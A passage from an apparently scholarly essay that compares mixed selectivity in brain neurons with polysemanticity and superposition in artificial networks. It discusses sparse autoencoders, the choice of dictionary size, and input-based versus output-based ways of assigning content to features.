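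Another possibility is that only populations of neurons have content, not single cells. This fits the results of the moving-dots task, where motion and colour each had their own direction in population activity, but few cells were dedicated to either. But a population that only links a stimulus to a response is as much a relay as a single cell that does the same, so a defender of this view must still explain what the population does with its content. The view also seems too strict, because it denies content to concept cells and to any cell whose response to a combination of variables turned out to guide several kinds of behaviour.

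If each nonlinear cell represents the combination that drives it, the XY cell has a simple content. R's content would be a list of four pairs, with a firing rate for each. No part of the task depends on that list, and R could misrepresent something only by departing from its usual rates. A mechanism that represents nothing can also fail in that way. This option therefore assigns content to many cells that do nothing recognisably representational.

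A more modest view is that each cell contributes part of a content that belongs to the population. When R's rate rises, the readout moves towards "mismatch". An unusually high rate after a matching pair therefore pushes the readout in the wrong direction, even if the other cells outweigh the effect. One drawback is that a cell's contribution depends on the readout, since the same rise moves the lever task's readout away from "Q followed by Q′". This view may also be hard to distinguish from the claim that only the population has content. Still, it fits irregular cells like R better than the alternatives do, while a conjunctive content is more plausible for a cell that responds to a combination with several uses.

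## Is polysemanticity in artificial networks the same thing as mixed selectivity?

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". One of its examples is a unit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in 2017, which responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Shi and colleagues, however, distinguish the two terms from each other and from superposition in their September 2026 review.

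| | Mixed selectivity | Polysemanticity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | one neuron | one unit | a whole layer |
| Condition | firing depends on two or more task variables | strong responses to several unrelated properties | more features than dimensions, each still recoverable |
| Depends on | which variables the experimenter tests | which properties the observer considers unrelated | what counts as a feature, and what kind of readout is available |

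A cell can have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), we can confidently call a unit polysemantic if the features it combines are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. In a typical monkey experiment, colour and rule are independent, but together they determine which response earns a reward. A cell that responds to red under only one rule therefore combines variables that interact in the task, whereas a unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars combines features with no comparable connection.

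### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network can give each feature a direction of length 1, with angles of 120 degrees between them:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A simple readout for a feature is the dot product of the activity and that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. A feature that is present therefore lowers the readouts of the other two by 0.5, an effect called interference.

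| Features present | Activity | Readouts for 1, 2 and 3 | Readouts with negative values set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, setting negative values to 0 removes the interference. If two are present, each readout falls to half its proper value. If all three are present, they cancel, so no readout can distinguish this from an input with no features.

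The network can tolerate these failures if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If three features each occur independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs, compared with 50% if each feature occurs in half of all inputs.

No other arrangement of three directions in a plane would make the largest overlap smaller. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the size of the largest overlap is at least

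√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

which is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this lower limit is only 0.03, so a large layer may be able to hold many extra features with much less interference.

### Adding dimensions and sharing them

Nonlinear mixing adds dimensions, whereas superposition fits features into fewer dimensions than there are features. In the task with matching pictures, the XY cell added a third dimension to the representation of two variables. In the 120-degree example, three features share two dimensions.

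They also differ in what downstream cells must compute. With nonlinear mixing, a downstream cell doesn't have to combine the variables nonlinearly itself, whereas the readout in the 120-degree example needs a nonlinear step to remove interference. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A readout that sets negative values to 0 recovers nearly all the variation in each feature if both are rare, whereas a linear readout never recovers more than half. In wider layers, linear readouts can work well if few features are present at once.

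Superposition also assumes that features add. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) shows that an image network's activity for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its activities for the two separately. It also points out that if the activity for each colour and shape only adds, a blue triangle with a red square produces the same total as a blue square with a red triangle. A cell that responded only to blue triangles would distinguish the two scenes because it combines colour and shape nonlinearly. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, and it departs from the additive code that superposition assumes. Counting "blue triangle" as another feature could restore additivity, but the cell would then have pure selectivity for that feature.

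The two ideas also usually apply to different kinds of variables. In most experiments on mixed selectivity, every variable has a value on every trial, and the values are about equally common, so the variables aren't sparse. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2015 analysis by Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma, in which mixing two stimuli made each harder to recover. In Orhan and Ma's numerical comparisons, mixing impaired recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Mixing can still help with classification, because an animal may need to know only how the stimuli combine.

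### Other causes of polysemantic units

Hacohen and Vishne's two cells show that units can respond to several features without superposition. The cells' activities add up to X and differ by Y, so each cell responds to both features, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles. Rotating a one-feature-per-unit code by 45 degrees produces this pattern without losing information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists such misalignment between features and units as one cause of polysemanticity. It also mentions noise added during training, which can lead a network to store features redundantly across shared units.

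Units can also become polysemantic by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed that this can happen even when a network has more than enough units for all its features. Because a network starts with random connections, several features may begin with the same unit, and training can then strengthen the overlap. As a simplified example, suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 units at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so about five pairs would share one, even though about 900 units would be unused.

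Sometimes a network needs a combination as a step in a computation. For example, it can multiply X and Y using the identity

XY = ((X + Y)² − (X − Y)²) / 4

A network that worked this way could have units for X + Y and X − Y. These units would look polysemantic to a researcher who tested X and Y separately, but the computation would use the combinations themselves.

In a language model, a unit that appears to respond to several concepts may be responding to a word they share. For instance, a unit that responds to river banks and savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound that earlier work had not examined.

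Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of the proposed causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. They describe a 2026 experiment in which Kong and colleagues split units into several smaller ones with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. On tasks involving logical rules, the networks became less polysemantic and more accurate, and accuracy improved most where the units had been most polysemantic. This suggests that sharing units between features can limit performance, whereas nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex seems to help.

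### Units that respond to pictures and names

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported units resembling human concept cells in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others each responded to pictures of a particular person and to that person's written name, like the Halle Berry unit in the human recordings.

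These CLIP units resemble concept cells mainly in their tuning. The part of CLIP that contains them receives only images, so it can process a written name but not a spoken one. Concept cells can also fire while a patient is recalling a story, before the patient says a name. CLIP has nothing like this recall, because it processes each image separately. It can also link a name to a thing without being able to tell which of the two is present. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP could classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it, whereas people would normally still recognise the apple.

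It is also unclear whether the Spider-Man unit is polysemantic. Spiders and a superhero are different, but they share part of a name, and spiders feature in the character's story. The same question arises for a concept cell that responds to two actresses from one television series.

### Is there superposition in the brain?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for signs of superposition in three brain datasets. They grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity across a population of neurons, and derived a direction in state space from each group. They then tested whether these directions or single neurons had preferences that were easier to recognise.

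For each neuron or direction, a program received the images that activated it most. The program then compared two more images and chose the one that looked more like the first set. If the chosen image usually produced the stronger response, the preference was easy to recognise. The program replaced human judges, and its agreement with them on an image classifier's units reached 0.71 for the early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

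The first dataset contained responses from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques to 1,379 images of faces and objects. The second contained responses from 159 neurons in a macaque face area to 2,100 faces. The third contained fMRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow, of eight people who each saw between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs. In the monkeys, the directions scored higher than single neurons or recording sites. They also scored higher than single voxels (the small cubes of tissue that fMRI measures) in the one person for whom Klindt and colleagues report this comparison. Directions also matched better than voxels between people and between sessions.

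Irina Higgins and colleagues had used the same recordings from the face area to argue that single neurons encode separate factors, such as particular ways faces vary. Klindt and colleagues compared the recordings with 400 artificial networks that had learned such factors from images. Single neurons matched some of the factors, but the directions tended to match them better.

These results are good evidence that the meaningful directions often don't line up with single neurons. But features that are rotated relative to the neurons, without superposition, would produce the same results. To establish superposition, researchers would also need to show that a population represents more features than it has dimensions. That is difficult with 449 sites, because the inferior temporal cortex contains far more neurons, and features that overlap in the sample could be at right angles in the whole population.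 Voxels are even less suitable because each one combines the activity of many neurons.

Part of the advantage may also come from averaging. A direction combines many noisy neurons, so it may rank images more reliably than one neuron does. Averaging can't explain the similar advantage in the image classifier, whose units have no such noise. But Klindt and colleagues also found an advantage in untrained classifiers, so directions can be easier to interpret than units even in a network that hasn't learned any features.

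The 2025 paper by Klindt and colleagues presents a theoretical case for superposition in both brains and artificial networks, without new recordings. It starts from the idea that the world has many more features than a network has units, but that only a few are present at a time. If N is the number of possible features and K is the largest number present at once, the number of units needed to recover them is roughly proportional to

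K · log(N / K)

With a million features and 20 present at once, this is about 216, using natural logarithms and ignoring a constant factor. A fairly small population could therefore carry a large number of sparse features. The argument also requires the population's activity to be a linear function of the features. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof of this for certain networks that learn to classify images, but acknowledge that it assumes as many dimensions as features, whereas superposition requires fewer dimensions than features. Their argument therefore shows that superposition would be useful to a brain, but not that brains use it.

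### Sparse autoencoders and neural recordings

The usual tool for finding features in superposition is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few directions at a time, drawn from a large learned set. In a common version, training minimises

‖y − Θz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

y is the layer's activity, the columns of Θ are the directions, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the amounts of each direction. The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most of the amounts at zero.

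Some researchers have begun to use such methods on neural recordings. *NLDisco*, a tutorial, applies sparse autoencoders to these recordings to find directions that correspond to an animal's behaviour or environment. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a related method, DUNL, which models a neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses to events. DUNL separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for an event's salience and another for its value. It can therefore analyse mixed responses, but finding two components in one neuron's activity doesn't show that a population has more features than dimensions.

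Other studies use brain data but apply the autoencoder to an artificial network. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies one to a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. Lepori and colleagues (2026) use features from language models to predict fMRI responses in eight people listening to language. Such features may help explain what drives brain activity, but they are directions in the artificial network's activity, so they can't show whether biological neurons use superposition.

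Even features found directly in recordings would need careful controls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the problem in its title. Similarly, in a 2026 study cited by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Neuroscientists could run the same analysis on artificial recordings that have the same overall statistics as the real ones but no features, much as Posani and colleagues did when they tested for clusters.

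### How close is the parallel?

The closest parallel to superposition may be the sharing of neurons between tasks. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti argued that the prefrontal cortex would soon run out of neurons if each had only one function. The case for superposition also rests on limited capacity. An animal rarely performs two tasks at once, so interference between them should be rare. A neuron that serves several unrelated tasks is therefore much like a polysemantic unit. The parallel is weaker for nonlinear mixing within one task, because the variables occur together on every trial and the readout depends on their interaction.

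A shortage of neurons is less likely to explain why some concept cells respond to several things. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons, or more than 30,000 for each object an adult may recognise. The region could still be short of neurons if it also represents a vast number of separate episodes, but a cell may instead respond to several things because they are associated with each other.

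Presenting two features separately and then together could help distinguish superposition from nonlinear mixing. If a population uses additive superposition, its response to the pair should be the sum of its responses to each feature, measured from baseline, and overlap between the two features' directions should distort the readouts by a predictable amount. If the neurons mix the features nonlinearly, the response to the pair should differ from that sum. Researchers would also have to account for the tendency of neurons to respond less to each of two stimuli when they appear together, which can happen without superposition or a useful interaction.

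## Which ways of assigning content carry over to artificial features?

Neuroscientists say that a prefrontal population represents motion and colour, although few of its cells respond to only one of them. If they are right, we shouldn't deny that a layer of an artificial network represents several unrelated things just because one of its units responds to all of them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as a single topic that neuroscience shares with research on artificial networks. They also report that the Hopfieldian view of the brain inspired representation engineering, which finds and edits concepts in a network's activity.

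### What the precedent establishes

This argument from precedent works only if neuroscientists are right about at least some mixed populations. Ramsey would probably say they haven't shown this, and neuroscientists were lukewarm about the word "represents" when Favela and Machery surveyed them. The argument also works only if polysemantic units resemble mixed cells in the relevant way, which is easier to defend. If two units have activities ½X + ½Y and ½X − ½Y, those activities sum to X whether the units are cells or computer code.

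So mixed selectivity in single units doesn't rule out content in the population, but the argument doesn't show which directions have content or what they represent. The case that a prefrontal population represents motion and colour rested on facts about that population, such as the monkeys' need for both properties and the match between the decoded stimulus and their mistakes. Researchers would need comparable facts for each artificial feature. Some features may not represent anything outside the network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that some correspond to properties of the system itself, much as a neuron's firing may reflect how alert an animal is.

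### Naming a unit by its strongest responses

Researchers named the "Aniston cell" after the pictures that made it fire, and often name artificial units the same way. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* ranked 50,000 generated images by how strongly they activated each unit in an image network. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, the top 20 images with maps of where the unit responded in each, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20 responses.

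The answer depended on how many images they used. When they repeated the test with 2 to 50 images, the share of units that passed fell as the number of images rose. The same problem affects concept cells, since a cell with several triggers can seem to have only one when a patient sees few pictures. The 20 images were also only 0.04% of the set.

To check the method, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 ten more images for each unit. Five activated the unit strongly, and five came from the half of the images that activated it least. GPT-5.4 sorted 79% of them correctly, against 50% by chance, so its descriptions were informative. But the test left out images that activated the unit moderately. If a unit responds strongly to zebras and moderately to striped shirts, a test like this might not show whether "zebra" or "stripes" is the better name. The researchers acknowledge that such judgements depend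 on the inputs, the procedure and how finely the observer divides up meanings.

They also found a unit in a language model that was highly selective for JavaScript. They used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, and measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if the selection includes most of the JavaScript and little else. The unit scored 0.98 out of 1. A second unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more broadly. Someone who looked only at a few strong responses to JavaScript might have given both units the same label.

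Even the first unit's score is evidence only about the information the unit carries. The researchers used the unit to sort code, but the experiment didn't test whether or how the language model itself uses that information.

### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

The population approach carries over most directly, because sparse autoencoders decompose a layer's activity into directions, not single units. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) treats features as patterns across many units.

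If a direction represents a property, it should represent the same property in different settings. In an example from an image network, Klindt and colleagues subtracted the activity for a ball from the activity for a pink ball, which should leave a direction for "pink". Adding this direction to the activity for an elephant gave a result close to the activity for a pink elephant. To use invented numbers, if a ball gives (1, 3), a pink ball (4, 4) and an elephant (2, 0), the direction for "pink" is (3, 1) and a pink elephant should give about (5, 1). This resembles testing whether a decoder trained on some of a monkey's pictures works on others.

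The evidence for this kind of addition is still thin. Klindt and colleagues present the pink elephant as a single local example. They have slightly broader evidence that the activities for separate objects add up. Across ten further examples, the summed activities matched better than a baseline, by a margin that would almost never occur by chance. Adding the images' pixels gave no such advantage.

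Sparse directions are also easier for people to interpret. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. People saw several words that scored highly on one dimension, plus one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse ones.

A direction that people can easily name isn't necessarily one that the network uses. Klindt and colleagues use interpretability as a proxy for the true features because those are unknown. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if a verbal description fits it well. Sparse autoencoders can therefore identify candidate vehicles, as regression did for the prefrontal population, but other evidence is needed to show that those vehicles represent anything.

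### The choice of dictionary

Experimenters choose variables when they design a task for an animal. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder don't have to name variables in advance, but they must choose the size of its dictionary (the set of directions it can use). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that dictionary size affects which features they find.

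They illustrate the problem with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and would use only one. The training method favours the larger set because it rewards descriptions that use few features at a time. With ten colours and ten shapes, the choice would be between 20 features and 100. Whether "blue square" is one feature or a combination of two therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher lets the dictionary have.

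Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The smaller dictionaries missed some information altogether. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

They then trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, to see whether they could be broken down further. This autoencoder described each direction using an average of four out of 2,304 simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw descriptions of a feature's parts picked the feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with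 20% by chance.

These parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the original directions. The Einstein direction may therefore contain something that isn't in the list, and the network might use it as a unit even though researchers can break it down. The autoencoders don't show whether either is true. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. This fits the pragmatic view that content depends partly on researchers' purposes.

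A realist could reply that the network's later layers might give us a reason to prefer one description. If they respond to "blue" in the same way whatever the shape, six features describe the computation better than nine. If the separate effects of blue and square don't predict how they respond to blue squares, the combination should count as its own feature.

Larger dictionaries don't guarantee simple features, either. The subtitle of *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) refers to "hidden polysemanticity and redundancy", so directions may be polysemantic too, even though researchers turned to them because single units were.

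### What a feature does downstream

Researchers can more thoroughly test accounts that base content on use in artificial networks than in brains, because they know every connection in an artificial network and can change any state. In the brain, they rarely know how strongly a recorded population connects to the neurons that use its output.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every candidate for the next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If we ignore later layers and some rescaling, a feature's effect on a token's score is the dot product of the feature's direction and the token's output weights. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 2), "war" has the weights (1, 1), and "price" has the weights (2, −1). Adding one unit of the feature raises the score for "war" by 3 and leaves the score for "price" unchanged. If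 the two tokens were equally likely before, "war" is now about 20 times as likely as "price".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this calculation to find the 20 tokens that each feature most favours. They gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token on the list when researchers amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

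In the language model Gemma 2, one feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly 0. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Features rarely scored high on both measures, and about 60% of those sampled had output scores below 0.01.

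Features in the first half of the network's layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. This resembles the cortex, where Tye and colleagues place pure selectivity mostly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures but may still represent something. Both scores depend on a list of tokens, and a feature could represent a property that no single token expresses.

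The size of the intervention matters too. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activity of the most active feature. An intervention this large, like strong electrical stimulation of the brain, shows what a feature can make the system do, which may differ from its effect at normal levels.

Other researchers have defined features by their effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a feature an "output feature" if it causes a property of the model's output that people can easily explain. One such feature made the model produce words about reputation, although the researchers found no simple description of the inputs that activated it. A name based on its strongest responses would have missed its effect on the output, which was clearer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*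 (2026) similarly finds that the features most closely correlated with a behaviour aren't always the best for producing it.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured how often descriptions based on a feature's inputs agree with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. They compared the two for 100 features of Gemma 2.

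| How the two descriptions related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They were similar | 41% |
| They covered different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| The output description was a more general version | 23% |
| They had no clear relation | 13% |

The researchers included only descriptions that had passed separate tests against the feature's inputs and its effects, so the disagreements weren't simply due to bad descriptions. The sample may also make agreement look more common than it is, because it leaves out features whose inputs or effects are hard to describe.

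### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Artificial networks have a large practical advantage because researchers can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, and change one direction while leaving the others alone. This matters most for accounts that tie content to what a system does with a state. Heemskerk, for example, limits content to what the system itself can decode, which researchers can check much more directly in a network than in a monkey. Ramsey's job description challenge is also easier to investigate in a network. Better access helps researchers find out whether a feature meets an account's conditions, but it doesn't make the feature a representation. Researchers can also know all of a network's connections without understanding them. Mante and colleagues had to analyse their own artificial network to learn how it ignored irrelevant motion.

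Artificial networks also have no evolutionary history. This would prevent their states from having functions only if natural selection were the sole source of functions. On accounts like Shea's, functions can also come from learning. Training is a plausible source of such functions because it strengthens connections that improve performance.

The kind of function that training provides may matter more. A monkey's reach succeeds only if there is fruit where its hand goes, whereas a language model's prediction succeeds in pretraining if it matches the next token. On a consumer account like Millikan's, a feature that makes the model more likely to predict "war" might represent only that the next word is "war", and nothing about conflict. Someone could reply that the feature is about conflict, since the prediction often succeeds because the text describes one. A similar question arises over whether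 a state in a frog's brain represents a fly or food.

Sparse autoencoders further complicate theories that base content on history, because researchers train them after the network has finished learning. The network's training therefore gives an autoencoder feature a function only if the network responds to that feature's direction. In some of Gemma 2's autoencoders, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning that nothing in the test data activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues managed to activate 62% of the dead features they tried in one kind of autoencoder and 9% in another. Of the features they revived, 73% responded to a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. A theory based on history gives little reason to assign content to a feature that responds only to such unusual prompts, though a theory based on what the network would do now might allow it.

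Cao's requirements for a receiver of signals raise a different problem for artificial networks. The next layer of a network meets them no better than a single neuron does, and a network that only classifies images or predicts text has no obvious equivalent of the whole organism to act as the receiver instead. For Egan, neither this problem nor the lack of an evolutionary history affects the computational theory proper, because she treats content as a gloss on the computation.

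Researchers also have less independent evidence about which variables matter in artificial networks. Neuroscientists know that a monkey needs to judge colour because they have made its juice depend on colour, and they can learn more from anatomy and from the animal's life outside the laboratory. Nobody has comparable evidence for a model trained on a vast collection of text. A realist needs such evidence to avoid simply choosing the features people find easiest to describe, whereas Hacohen and Vishne already give the researcher's focus a role in assigning content.

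One partial check is whether separately trained networks develop the same units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found such shared units in both language and image models, and they tended to respond more selectively than the rest. The JavaScript unit was one of them. The number of shared units grew more slowly than the total number of units, roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has only about four times as many shared ones. Agreement between networks may also reflect similarities in their training data, and it doesn't show what each network does with the units.

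### A feature for business rivalry and war

The methods can give different results for the same feature, as an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues shows. The feature responds mainly to sentences about competition in finance and business, but when active it promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The researchers combine these findings and conclude that the feature promotes talk of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

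We would call the feature "business competition" if we named it by its strongest responses, and "war" if we named it by its effects. Treating it as a direction instead of a unit would specify what kind of vehicle it is, but not which name is right. A different dictionary might split it into several features, such as one for trade wars and another for bidding wars, or merge it with a broader one for conflict. Leask and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, though they studied other features.

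The candidates differ on what counts as an error. Suppose the feature is strongly active during a news story about two firms that keep outbidding each other, but the next word is "contest". Now suppose the feature is inactive during a history of a military campaign, and the next word is "war".

| What the feature represents | Active before "contest" | Silent before a literal "war" |
|---|---|---|
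| Business competition | correct | correct |
| The next word is "war" | error | error |
| The text is about to call a rivalry a war | error | correct |
| Nothing | neither | neither |

The third content fits the reported evidence best because it explains both when the feature is active and what it promotes. This conclusion is tentative, since combining two descriptions doesn't show that the network uses the combination. The feature might just relay a signal from sentences about business to the word "war".

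Researchers could first reduce the feature's activity, within its normal range, in texts where "trade war" or "bidding war" is about to appear. If "war" became less likely there but not in military histories, that would support the third content over the second. They could then ask the model whether the two firms were on friendly terms. If the same change made the model more likely to answer yes, the feature would have a use beyond choosing the next word. A content about rivalry could explain both effects, while the sceptic's relay would explain only the first.
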